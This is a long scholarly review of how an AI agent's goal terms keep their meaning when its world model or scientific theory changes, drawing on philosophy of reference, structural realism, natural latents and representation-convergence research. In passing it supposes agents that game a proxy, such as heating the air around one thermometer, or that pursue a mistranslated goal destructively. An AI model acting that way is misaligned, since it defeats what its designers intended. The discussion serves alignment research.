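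An agent could face these problems long before it discovers new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. It might also find a more efficient way to represent diamonds while its physics stayed the same, and its utility function would then have to apply to the new representation.

### Goals that depend on someone else's model

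*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes a way to find the referent of a goal term in a model that the agent has yet to learn. The designers write specifications, which may include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. The agent learns a model of its environment, then looks for structures in the model that match the specifications and calculates utility from the state of those structures. Hibbard uses his dogs to explain why utility should depend on a model instead of on observations. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are actually happy.

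This is close to the description theory, with the specification as the description. Hibbard acknowledges that nothing may match the specification, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. If an agent with a specification of phlogiston fails, it only needs a new instruction, but if it keeps searching, it could dismantle many combustible objects without ever finding phlogiston.

The dogs' happiness is what statisticians call a latent variable, a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe. Most of what people value is latent in this sense. For example, they want their friends to be happy, not just look happy. By 2020, AI researchers were using the name "pointers problem" for the question of which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model.

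This makes the translation harder than in de Blanc's corridor example, where the programmers understand the old ontology and write the utility function in it themselves. In the pointers problem, the old ontology is inside a person's head. An AI trying to help can observe what the person says and does, but not their model or values directly. Some of those values may never show up in behaviour, such as caring about the happiness of strangers whom none of the person's choices will ever affect.

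Suppose an AI that knows modern chemistry works for a doctor in 1775 who wants patients to have air with little phlogiston. If it predicts the effects of its actions with the doctor's model, it knows exactly what the doctor values but will make mistakes about the air. If it uses its own model, its predictions are good, but that model has no variable for phlogiston. It could show the doctor descriptions of possible sickrooms and ask which is best, but the doctor would rank them by what the descriptions mention. If a candle burned equally well in two rooms and the nitrous air test gave the same reading, the doctor would rank them equally, even if one contained carbon monoxide.

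The problem may have no solution for some values. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to the ghosts' happiness. But people have had to give up beliefs before, and they often have views about what should happen next. An AI could try to learn what the person would want it to do in that case, instead of imposing a map from outside. For example, the doctor might say that if there is no phlogiston, the patients should still be able to breathe. Learning this would be much like recording which of Kitcher's two soliloquies applied to the goal.

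Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) questions the assumption, behind much of this discussion, that utility must be a function of complete physical states of the universe. If the basic facts are about quarks, a utility function that concerns beauty must include a way of detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks. Demski prefers a framework from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns values directly to events, such as "the room is warm". To be consistent, the value of an event must equal the average value of the different ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. Tables and chairs then have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from its experience.

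For a goal like "keep the room warm", this is an improvement because the agent can learn that warmth goes with fast-moving molecules without rewriting the goal. But "there is caloric in the room" would remain an event in its system, with a probability near zero, and the value it had assigned to that event would not determine whether it should value energy, entropy or temperature instead. A review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues more broadly that the framework offers at best a hint of a solution until someone explains what language describes the events and how observations should change their values.

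### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* asks what an agent should do when something it values turns out to be made of something unexpected. It imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake, wants the world to be warm, and would not be content merely to feel warm. Scientists then prove that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the random motion of particles.

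Some members of the species might despair, concluding that heat does not exist and that there are only particles without a temperature. Others might reply that heat was made of moving particles all along and is still there in the warm water. Arbital recommends the second response as a default, so that if something we value turns out to consist of certain parts, we feel about those parts, arranged in that way, as we felt about the whole.

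Kripke treats the identity of heat and molecular motion as a discovery about what the word "heat" refers to. Arbital accepts the discovery and adds a separate question about what to value. When people respond to the discovery by saying that there is no such thing as heat, Arbital interprets them as expressing the view that only fundamental heat would be worth caring about, and no experiment can refute that view.

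A confused agent that has feelings about heat but doesn't know how to connect them with particles can resolve its confusion in two ways. It can stop caring about heat, or it can care about disordered kinetic energy as it used to care about warmth. Either result is consistent, and an agent that had reached one would see no reason to switch to the other. Arbital therefore concedes that the desire to be consistent is not enough to determine which the confused agent should choose. It appeals instead to an intuition the agent may share, that giving every outcome a utility of zero isn't especially sensible.

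An agent without this intuition would make no mistake about physics or logic by letting the stove go out. Designers therefore can't rely on intelligence alone to make an agent translate its goal as they would. They must either build a preference for rescuing goals into the agent or find that it already has one.

Some rescues are more complicated. If the species had valued both the "heat" of a fireplace and the "heat" of chilli peppers, they would find that only the fireplace's heat comes from moving particles. They could decide that there were two valuable kinds of heat, or the discovery might change how they felt about one of them.

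Arbital also uses the example of someone who believed that heat is a fluid, caloric, and that this fluid is what makes warmth good. After the fluid theory fails, they could look for the thing most like caloric, which might be electricity. They could also return to how they felt about warmth before they learned the theory, and connect that feeling to the new physics. Arbital calls this second approach "rewind and rescue" and finds it more appealing when the explicit theory arose from a factual mistake.

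This suggestion helps the agent with the stove more than any earlier one. Matching the description of caloric led the agent to energy or entropy, but retracing the designers' steps leads it to their wish for a warm room, and so to temperature. The suggestion also improves on de Blanc's translation of the phlogiston goal, because designers who wanted breathable air would not accept carbon monoxide.

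Like the causal-historical theory, the method goes back to an earlier point of contact, but that point is the reason for the goal, not the first use of the word. People can do this because they still have the feelings they started with, but an agent that has only the sentence "keep caloric in the room" has nothing to go back to unless its designers recorded why they wanted caloric there. Arbital also leaves open how far back to go. People have reached many of their best moral principles partly through factual errors, and an agent that discarded every belief with a mistake in its history might lose some that its designers would want to keep.

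### Why an agent cannot leave the question open

Historians of science do not have to decide what every old term referred to. They can say that Newton's "mass" referred partly to each of two quantities, or that the evidence about Priestley's intentions is too thin. An agent has to act, and doing nothing is also a choice, so it needs a way to choose even when the facts about reference do not determine which option is best.

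Once de Blanc's method has found a map φ, it can always rank the new states, because U∘φ gives each one a number. In the corridor, it gives 1 to the fourth cell and 0.496 to the third, although the old goal may not determine which cell the designer meant. The agent can act on these numbers, but they are not evidence that there is a fact about which cell the old goal referred to.

Sometimes the agent can wait for its designers to clarify its goal. A body in a laboratory will still be there after they choose between rest mass and relativistic mass, but people in a cold room may die if the designers take too long to decide what to do about "caloric". The agent could keep the stove lit while it asks, but it would have to treat the warm room as the safe state to preserve, which it cannot learn from the word "caloric".

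An instruction to consult the programmers can also fail because, as Arbital points out, it too uses an ontology. If the agent's model describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the agent then learns that the universe is made of quantum fields, it has to translate "programmer" into the new model before it can identify whom to consult.

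## Continuity of structure: from structural realism to natural latents, 1989–2026

De Blanc's method matches a model's states to those of a new model by their pattern, not their names. Some philosophers think structure carries over between scientific theories in a similar way. In 1989 the British philosopher John Worrall proposed structural realism, the view that a theory's structure survives theory change but its account of what things are does not. Others have since tried to prove that some of this structure must survive. If they are right, a designer could choose goal terms that are certain to have counterparts in a later theory.

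### Equations that outlived the ether

Worrall's main example is light. In the 1820s Fresnel treated light as a vibration of an elastic solid ether and worked out how much of it glass reflects. For one direction of vibration his formula, ignoring the sign, is:

reflected amplitude ÷ incoming amplitude = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

Here i is the angle of the arriving light and r is the angle of the light inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular. Light that arrives at 45 degrees continues at about 28 degrees in ordinary glass, so the ratio is 0.30. Brightness is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9 per cent of the light. Maxwell's theory gives exactly the same formula without an elastic solid. Fresnel took the amplitude to describe the motion of ether particles, whereas in Maxwell's theory it describes the strength of a field.

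The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes Worrall's conclusion that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". Realists who believe only in the structure can accept Laudan's list of successful theories with terms that refer to nothing, and still explain why Fresnel's predictions came out right.

Psillos defended realism by arguing that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. Worrall thought this missed the point, and James Ladyman, who wrote the encyclopedia entry on structural realism, agrees. The ether has more in common with the field than modern atoms have with the indivisible particles of antiquity, yet physicists kept the word "atom" and dropped "ether". Ladyman thinks a term can keep referring while scientists change their minds about almost everything else, so showing that it refers does little to show that the old theory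 was nearly true.

He uses phlogiston to make the opposite point, that structure can survive when the central term refers to nothing. Phlogiston chemists and Lavoisier both held that burning, breathing and roasting metals are the same kind of process, and that smelting ore is the reverse process. Chemists could also translate the phlogistonists' affinity tables, which ranked substances by how readily they combine, into Lavoisier's terms.

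A designer in 1775 could have used this by giving the agent the goal "reverse what burning does to the air". After the change of theory, the agent would then have added oxygen and removed carbon dioxide, and it would have had a reason to remove carbon monoxide too, since smouldering fires produce it. Unlike "remove phlogiston", this goal also has a stopping point, which is when the air is as it was before the fire. But the goal works because chemists on both sides could apply "burning" and "air" to the same fires and the same jars. So the designer doesn't need "phlogiston" to refer to anything, but does need the words in the new goal to refer.

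### A pattern that fits too much

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell that claims about structure alone are too easy to satisfy. If we claim only that certain things stand in relations with a certain pattern, any collection with enough members will satisfy the claim, because we can always define relations that produce the pattern. Five pebbles, for example, can have the structure of a family of five if we stipulate which pebble counts as the parent of which. Nespica argues in *On the Unity and Continuity of Science* that a version of this objection applies to Worrall.

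Even a real physical equation can fit more than one subject. The equation that Joseph Fourier published in 1822 for heat spreading through a solid also describes ink spreading through still water. An agent that knew only that its goal concerned "the quantity that obeys this equation" could not tell whether that quantity was temperature or the concentration of ink, unless something also tied the structure to particular observations.

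### Schurz's correspondence theorem

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz supplied such a tie in a theorem he proved in 2009. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, explains that it concerns an old theory T and a successor T\*, which may describe the world quite differently. It has four conditions:

1. The two theories share a vocabulary for describing observations, and both apply to at least two kinds of test, A₁, A₂ and so on.
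2. T contains an expression φ that each test can detect. Under A₁, a thing has φ exactly if it reacts in way R₁, and under A₂, exactly if it reacts in way R₂. Anyone who accepts T can therefore predict the result of one test from the result of another.
3. T\* yields the same predictions, and scientists need its own theoretical description of the thing to derive them.
4. Neither theory implies, from its account of what a thing is like, which tests anyone will carry out on it.

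The conclusion is that T\* contains an expression φ\* such that, for anything x undergoing one of these tests,

φ(x) ↔ φ\*(x)

Zinc, for example, turns to calx when roasted in air, and it dissolves in acid and gives off inflammable air. Phlogiston chemists explained both results by saying that zinc is rich in phlogiston, and they could use how a metal behaved when roasted to predict how it would behave in acid. Modern chemists make the same prediction because zinc is electropositive, meaning that it readily gives up electrons. Within these tests, being rich in phlogiston goes with the same results as being electropositive.

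The harder part of the proof is showing that T\* has a single φ\* for all the tests, not a different description for each. Schurz collects the descriptions in T\* that go with positive results and those that go with negative ones. The fourth condition lets him show that the second group is the denial of the first, so that together they define one property. Because T and T\* may contradict each other, and contradictory premises imply anything, he uses only the part of T that links φ to the tests, which is consistent with T\*.

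Copper forms a calx when roasted but gives off no inflammable air in hydrochloric acid, so treating richness in phlogiston as a yes-or-no property leads to a false prediction about it. Schurz allows φ to be a quantity, and ranking metals by how much phlogiston they hold, like the modern ranking by how easily they lose electrons, could account for copper's behaviour.

Schurz finds counterparts for "rich in phlogiston" and "release of phlogiston", but not for "phlogiston" itself. The reactions that Schurz and Votsis compare suggest why. When a metal dissolves in acid, the escaping phlogiston corresponds to hydrogen, but when a metal is roasted, the escaping phlogisticated air corresponds only to hot air. Schurz says the old theory was right about the *outer* structure of "release of phlogiston", which is how the process is connected to what chemists observed, but wrong about its *inner* structure,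 the idea that a substance called phlogiston comes out.

### Four goals inside and outside the tests

The instruction "remove phlogiston from the air" uses the part of phlogiston theory that has no counterpart in modern chemistry. "Make this air less phlogisticated" would have been better, because Priestley could test for that with a candle and with nitrous air, and the results of both tests depend on the amount of oxygen.

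Carbon monoxide is again a problem. Modern chemists do not share the old expectation that a mouse will live wherever a candle burns well, so the third condition fails for air that contains carbon monoxide, and the theorem does not apply to it. This time, however, the agent can detect the problem. If it finds a candle burning beside a dead mouse, it knows that one of the old predictions has failed and that it should stop relying on the correspondence, but it does not know what to do next.

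Newtonian mass fits the theorem well at low speeds. Rest mass and relativistic mass both correspond to it there, and Schurz shows that any two counterparts must agree within the range of the tests. These two masses agree only approximately, so we have to state the old predictions to a limited precision, such as the nearest gram. Outside that range they can differ, and the agent with the accelerator, at 60 per cent of the speed of light, is far outside it. Schurz mentions that joining the two with "or" would give a single counterpart, but he calls this a formal trick that leaves the ambiguity in place.

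Schurz matches the amount of caloric in a substance with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. An agent that accepted this match would maintain the temperature of the room and keep the stove lit, which is what the occupants need. But the match pairs an amount with an average, so it holds only for a fixed quantity of one substance that neither melts nor boils. The quantity of air in a leaky room isn't fixed, so the agent reaches the right answer in a case the theorem doesn't cover.

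The theorem is attractive to designers because it can also be applied to future theories. Schurz adds an assumption he calls minimal realism, which is that some ideal theory describes the world approximately and meets the theorem's conditions, though people may never find it. Any expression in today's theories that several kinds of test can measure then has a counterpart in that ideal theory. This suggests preferring goal terms that several different kinds of test can detect. Schurz finds no counterparts in Newton's physics for Aristotle's causes of motion, because Aristotle had a separate cause for each kind of motion. But the theorem guarantees only that the new theory can express φ\*, perhaps in a long, artificial phrase its users would never think of.

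### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask a similar question about probabilistic models: when can one agent be sure that its concepts will translate into those of another agent with a different model? They give the change from an old scientific theory to a new one as an application.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable parts of the world. The old theorist explains them with a latent variable L, and the new theorist with a latent variable M. The result uses three conditions:

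- **Agreement on observables:** the two models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂ taken together.
- **Mediation:** a latent explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. For L, this means P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) P(X₂ | L).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the latent. For L, this means L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent is one that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the gas in two well-separated regions. Each region contains so many molecules that we can work out the temperature from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Once we know the temperature, X₁ gives us practically no further information about X₂, and vice versa.

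Theorem 1 is that if a latent L satisfies redundancy and a latent M satisfies mediation, then L is a function of M. Suppose we know the value of M. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal L, so they always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither can vary, so only one value of L is possible once we know M. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that any information available from both X₁ and X₂ must have passed through M.

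The translatability theorem adds a converse. Suppose the two theorists agree on the observables and both latents satisfy mediation. Then the old theorist can be certain that L is a function of M, whatever M turns out to be, if and only if L is natural. The "if" half is Theorem 1. For the "only if" half, the new theorist can use X₁ itself as the latent, because X₁ cannot vary once it is known and is then independent of X₂. If L is a function of every permitted M, it is therefore a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, as redundancy requires.

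If the agent's utility depends on L, and L is a function of M, the agent can work out its old utilities from its new model. By this theorem, de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal can still calculate the temperature from any new model that explains why separate parts of the gas are equally warm, whatever else it contains, without searching for a map that minimises a sum of errors.

Caloric does better here than under most of the philosophers' accounts. If "the caloric in the room" means whatever a thermometer in either corner registers, it is close to a natural latent and translates as temperature. But the conditions don't single out temperature, because any one-to-one relabelling of a natural latent is also a natural latent. In the leaky room, the entropy of the air falls as the temperature rises, so entropy carries the same information and also meets the conditions. The agent has to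 look at the old model, in which more caloric goes with higher readings, to know that it should light the stove rather than put it out.

### Small errors and an agent that chooses its cases

Natural latents are rarely exact, so the theorems allow for errors, measured in bits. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about L that remains after we have seen only one of the observables. The mediation error measures how far the observables are from being independent once we know M. The uncertainty about L that remains when we know M is then at most

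mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. L is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch almost always has the same majority, so seeing it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about L. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero, and knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about L.

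The limit of 0.12 bits is an average over cases. It allows a 50/50 guess in 12 per cent of cases and certainty in the rest, and in the coin example nearly all of the uncertainty does come from coins that are close to fair. That may be good enough for a scientist who wants a concept that usually carries over. But an agent that acts on the world is not confined to the usual cases, and it may seek out the ones where the translation is poor.

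An agent's actions can also destroy the natural latent. A room with no heating settles to nearly one temperature. With the stove lit, it may be 30 °C beside the stove and 12 °C by the window, so neither temperature can be inferred from the other. An agent that wanted to raise "the temperature of the room" could heat the air around one thermometer. To rule this out, the designer would need a latent that stays natural under everything the agent might do, which is a much stronger requirement than naturalness in an undisturbed room.

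### When the new theory predicts something else

Scientists usually adopt a new theory partly because its predictions differ from the old theory's. The agreement condition fails for the observables on which the two theories disagree.

The discovery that water is H₂O is a simple example. Chemists before the 1780s thought water was an element. Their successors expected it to split into two gases, and in 1800 an electric current split it. The predictions about water changed, but most people would say the concept survived.

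Wentworth and Lorell can accept this, because X₁ and X₂ need not include everything the two theorists can observe. They could be the ordinary behaviour of two cups of liquid from the same well: how the liquid tastes, boils and puts out a fire. The kind of liquid in the well is then roughly a natural latent, since either cup is enough to identify it and it explains why the cups are alike. Chemists before and after the discovery agreed about all of this, so the concept carries over. But it is broader than Putnam's, because an agent whose goal used this latent would accept the XYZ of Twin Earth in its tank.

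The other goals divide in the same way. Each half of a long series of measurements like Thomson's gives nearly the same ratio of mass to charge, and the ratio explains why the halves agree. The ratio was therefore a natural latent in 1897, and it survived quantum theory. Newtonian mass is close to a natural latent over weighings and slow pushes. Over fast pushes, Newton and Einstein predict different results, so the theorem gives no value for the Newtonian mass of a body at 60 per cent of the speed of light. Schurz's theorem has the same limit. It also requires φ to show up in each test, much as a natural latent has to be readable from each part.

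A new theory can also break the mediation condition. Suppose a source emits pairs of electrons whose spins always come out opposite when physicists measure them along the same axis. The obvious explanation is that each electron leaves the source with a definite spin. That spin would be a natural latent, because either measurement reveals it and it explains the correlation. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, however, every pair leaves the source in the same state, and the results are still perfectly correlated given that state. The two theories predict the same results along that axis, but nobody can calculate the supposed spin from the quantum state. A goal about the electrons' spins before measurement would therefore have no counterpart in the new theory.

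A designer can check whether a goal term is a natural latent using only the old model, but can only guess whether the next theory will match that model's predictions about the relevant observables and explain them with a latent that mediates between them.

### Bridge laws and borderlands

Wentworth also defends a stronger claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the physical world is full of such summaries and that a wide range of minds will come to use the same ones. This is close to the view, once defended by Putnam and the philosopher Richard Boyd, that successive theories converge on the truth. The functions that connect the new latents to the old ones also resemble bridge laws, which link the terms of two theories. The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that one theory reduces to another if its laws follow from the other's laws together with bridge laws. Critics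 of reduction raised many objections over the following decades, and several of them apply here.

One is that a term may have no single counterpart, as with Newton's "mass".

Some quantities also depend on choices that the underlying physics does not dictate. To calculate the entropy of a gas in classical physics, we divide the possible positions and velocities of its molecules into cells and count the ways of filling them. Classical physics does not fix the size of the cells. Halving the cell for each molecule adds Boltzmann's constant times the logarithm of 2 to the entropy per molecule. If we use no cells and work with the exact probabilities, the entropy of an isolated gas never changes. So it is hard to see entropy as a summary that any mind would find in the gas.

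A third difficulty is that a new theory does not always settle into the old one as some quantity shrinks to zero, though textbooks often present it that way. Ray optics, which treats light as straight lines, is supposed to be what remains of wave optics when the wavelength becomes negligible. In ray optics, the bright curve that a lamp casts on the surface of a cup of coffee is infinitely bright, but in wave optics its brightness is finite, with fine fringes alongside. That brightness rises by about 26 per cent each time the wavelength halves, without ever settling at a value. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining such cases, on the border between two theories, takes concepts from both. If he is right, a mind that learns about the world at one scale may have no smooth way to reach the concepts that suit another.

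These objections count against the hypothesis more than against the theorems. Wentworth and Lorell state that natural latents do not always exist, so entropy or the brightness of a caustic curve could fail to be one without contradicting the theorems. The objection about cells does not apply to temperature, because changing the cells' size does not change the temperature, and either part of the gas is still enough to determine it. The comparison with Nagel also leaves out a difference in timing. We need both theories to write down a bridge law, but someone who has only the old theory can test for a natural latent before the new one exists, which is when a designer has to choose a goal term.

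The reply is a large concession, because if the theorems hold only under certain conditions, someone has to find out how often the things designers care about meet them. In the leaky room, where the number of molecules changes, comparisons of entropy depended on the size of the cells until quantum theory fixed that size. An agent of 1890 with a goal about entropy would therefore have been following a convention.

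### Do separate AI models form the same concepts?

If the world pushes different minds towards the same concepts, AI models from different companies might share concepts too. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) splits this into four claims: that models share some structure, that they share more of it over time, that the shared structure is accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. Most of the evidence concerns the first two.

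A common test compares two models by counting shared neighbours, the inputs that both models treat as most similar to a given input. Other tests compare the whole pattern of distances. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models can score higher on such tests by chance. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, the upward trend in whole-pattern measures largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the correction itself can remove the whole-pattern trend because of how it handles a model's many layers. They regard convergence of the whole pattern as an open question.

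Language models and image models also become more alike as the language models improve. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) confirms this for newer models when the image captions are clean and informative, but finds that a language model and an image model still match much less closely than two models of the same type.

Some of the similarity between models has nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On one measure of similarity, untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864 and trained models only 0.612, so the models' shared design accounts for a large part of such scores. The trained models were most alike in how they took in a problem, but this similarity did not extend to how they reasoned to an answer.

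*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about individual concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity inside a model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which people can often label, for example as a topic or a tone. Researchers normally train a new dictionary for every model. Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. They gave all four models the same passages and required the same features to represent each model's activity, though in half of the training steps a single model determined which features were used.

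The shared dictionary retained 96.6 per cent of the variance that separate dictionaries explained. The strengths of its features correlated 1.8 times as highly across models as those of features paired up from separately trained dictionaries. In one check, a single label fitted all four models for 88 of 90 features. The team then froze the dictionary and attached models that had not been used to make it. One of these, Hunyuan-1.8B, did slightly better with the frozen dictionary than with one made for it alone.

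The models were less alike in how they used each feature. Scores for how each feature relates to a model's input and output correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48 across models. The training also rewards two of the three kinds of sharing the team measured, which explains some of the similarity, though the attached models are a fairer test. All four original models are small and the team used English web text, so larger models and other languages remain untested.

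### Shared concepts and a goal after a change of theory

The frozen dictionary comes closest to the designer's problem, because it applies an existing vocabulary to a later model. If a designer had attached a goal to one of the dictionary's features, the new model would probably have a feature that responds to the same passages. That would partly solve the pointers problem for concepts that both models have.

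The move from the earlier models to the later ones is still some way from a change of theory. The later models learned from much the same kind of text, and none of the models had discovered that a central concept of the others was mistaken. Agreement among models also cannot show that a concept refers to anything. In 1775 chemists in England, Sweden and Germany shared the concept of phlogiston and used it to make many of the same predictions. A common dictionary of their ideas would have had a clear entry for phlogiston, although it does not exist. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that similar internal structure is not enough to fix what a representation is about.

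Agreement about neighbours is also not enough for an agent that has to weigh one outcome against another. Two models could match on which jars of air are most alike but differ on how much better one jar is than the next. An agent choosing between improving the air in one sickroom a great deal and improving it slightly in three needs to know the amounts.

Researchers could address the real question more directly by training one model only on texts from before 1775 and another on modern chemistry. Suppose the modern model had a feature that matched the old model's "phlogisticated air" for every jar in Priestley's experiments. An agent could then use the match to tell which of those jars its designer would have called bad. It could not do so for a jar containing carbon monoxide, where the candle and the mouse give opposite results, because the old model's training included no case in which the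 two tests disagreed.

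## Theories of reference applied to AI systems, 2018–2026

Matching an old model to a new one can preserve a goal term's referent only if the term had a referent in the old model. Priestley's words were connected to the gas in his jars because he had made the gas, breathed it and told other people about it. It is less obvious what could connect a number inside a neural network, or a word that a language model prints, to anything outside the computer.

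### A credit score of 550

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman called Lucie who applies for a mortgage. The bank's neural network, SmartCredit, takes in her financial records and social media history as a list of about 100,000 numbers and outputs a number between 1 and 1,000. Lucie scores 550, which is very poor, and the bank turns her down. She wants to know what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness.

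The bank can show her the network's 150,000 or so connections, but they do not answer her question. With different training data, the same initial network could have ended up predicting people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever conclude that what the output is about depends on facts outside the network, as Kripke and Putnam held for words. Kripke's mechanism needs adapting, however, because SmartCredit never pointed at anything and has no intention to use a term as its teachers did. They therefore look for something in the machine's history that does the same job, and find it in the training:

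1. Programmers collect old cases and label each one "high risk" or "low risk".
2. The network produces an output for each case.
3. A scoring function compares the outputs with the labels.
4. The program adjusts the network's connections to improve the score, and the cycle repeats.

On this account, the output is about high risk because the scoring rewarded the network for matching labels for high risk.

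This leaves open whether the referent is what the labelled cases have in common or what the person labelling them had in mind. Suppose a programmer mistakenly marks three reliable borrowers as high risk. On the first reading, the output may be about a single property, that of being either high risk or one of those three people. The second reading avoids this, but it would be worse for a designer in 1775 who labelled jars of air as rich or poor in phlogiston, because the designer had in mind a substance that does not exist. On the first reading, the jars labelled "rich" have a lack of oxygen in common, so an agent trained to correct this condition would add oxygen.

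The choice of scoring function can matter too. Suppose the network gives a high-risk borrower a 1 per cent chance of being high risk, and later lowers this to 0.1 per cent. Under the Brier score, a common scoring function, the penalty rises from 1.960 to 1.996, less than 2 per cent. Under the logarithmic score, also common, it rises from 2 to 3. If SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators, the two functions might anchor it to different properties, such as "high risk" and "high risk or a bitcoin speculator".

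Cappelen and Dever would decide what a system's output refers to by asking which interpretation gives its users the most knowledge. For a bank's credit-scoring network, the answer depends on how many bitcoin speculators apply for loans and whether the bank is willing to lend to them. Two banks could therefore run identical networks with identical training and get outputs that refer to different properties. This may be acceptable for interpreting a credit score, but it would be an awkward way to fix an agent's goal, because the goal's referent could change when the users changed their policy, even if nobody had modified the agent.

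### Retraining a detector

In an appendix on whether reference survives changes to a system, Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training, until its outputs differ from many of the original labels. The detector may have become better at finding cancer than the doctors who labelled the cases. Or "cancer" may lump together different diseases, and the detector may now be tracking a sounder category. Or it may have drifted to a meaningless combination of blood features.

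In the second possibility, the theory changes slightly, and the original training does not determine whether the output is still about cancer. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until people develop stable ways of interpreting these systems, perhaps in a hundred years. An agent with the goal of destroying cancer would have to act before then.

Deliberate retraining can also change what a system is about. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a program learns to predict which borrowers will default. Its programmer notices that some mistakes cost more than others and retrains it on the money each mistake loses. Suppose the old version makes two mistakes that cost £50,000 each, and the new one makes ten that cost £1,000 each. The new version makes five times as many mistakes about who will default but loses a tenth as much money. They suggest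 that it has become a detector of *costly* defaults, and that by this standard it is not making more mistakes.

Tests based on the new scoring will show an improvement even if the goal term's referent has changed. To notice the change, the designer has to keep the old cases with their old labels and test the new version on them too.

Finally, the programmer lets the program learn from the bank's overall finances, and no longer knows which feature of an application it responds to. Cappelen and Dever think that describing the program as looking for loans that are good for the bank confuses the feature with the reason for looking for it. If a human adviser described his method that way, the bank would feel that he was withholding it.

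The paper is right about the program's verdicts, but the program's reason for them may be a better guide to its final goal. If the program pursues the bank's financial health, a change in the feature it detects is only a change of means. Means and final goal are harder to distinguish if the program can also revise its own scoring, a possibility the paper discusses.

### Do language models' words refer?

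A language model learns from text that people wrote, so its words already have a history of use. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants might trace it in the sand by accident, or a student called Luke, who has learned about Peano only from one false sentence, might text it to a friend. The ants' pattern refers to nobody, but Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though Gödel proved the result.

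Luke refers to Peano despite his false belief, as in Kripke's case of Gödel and Schmidt, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that a model's isolation from the world need not prevent its words from referring. They leave open whether a model belongs to such a community, and whether it can have even an implicit intention to use words as the community does.

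If a language model can inherit the reference of its words from earlier human use, this helps the designer of an agent told to keep electrons in a trap. The model can revise its physics, or learn from newer textbooks, without changing the history that connects "electron" to Thomson's cathode ray tube. However, Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many linguistic communities at once, which could make the reference of its words indeterminate. For example, a model trained on both Newton and Einstein has inherited more than one use of "mass".

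Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history does not determine its referent even for people. The history of "water" on Earth can explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to the XYZ of Twin Earth, because XYZ played no part in it. But it cannot explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because every sample of water anyone has named also contained oxygen. This is a form of the qua problem, and deferring to chemists does not remove it, because chemists themselves mean slightly different things by "water" when they want a warm bath for a flask and when they study isotopes.

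A defender of the models could say that people solved this problem long ago and that models only borrow the result. But in Kripke's account, borrowers must intend to use a word as their teachers did, so the question Mandelkern and Linzen left open remains. Ostertag grants that models' words could refer if models have such intentions, or if reference does not require them, but doubts that either is true.

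In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that nothing settles what a language model's sentences mean, because the model lacks the intentions that settle what a speaker's ambiguous words mean. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone who hears her assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what she said to be false, so her intention settles the meaning even when another interpretation is more natural. A speaker who repeats an overheard sentence can rely on someone else's intention, but they regard such uses of ambiguous words as rare.

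On this view, a model's own words have no referents, so retraining could not change what they refer to. The designer's instruction would still have a meaning, so an agent could keep the original instruction and go back to it rather than work from its own paraphrase. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the word "tall", which needs a comparison class, they set aside cases in which a model's output depends on a user's earlier prompt.

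### What the designers built it to do

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the missing intentions could belong to the people who design the models. A thermostat intends nothing, but it displays a truth when it displays the temperature, because its makers designed it to do so. Similarly, designers built language models to produce true and relevant sentences, and to the extent that they succeeded, the sentences can be true or false. A duplicate model that arose by accident would produce the same text, but none of it would be true.

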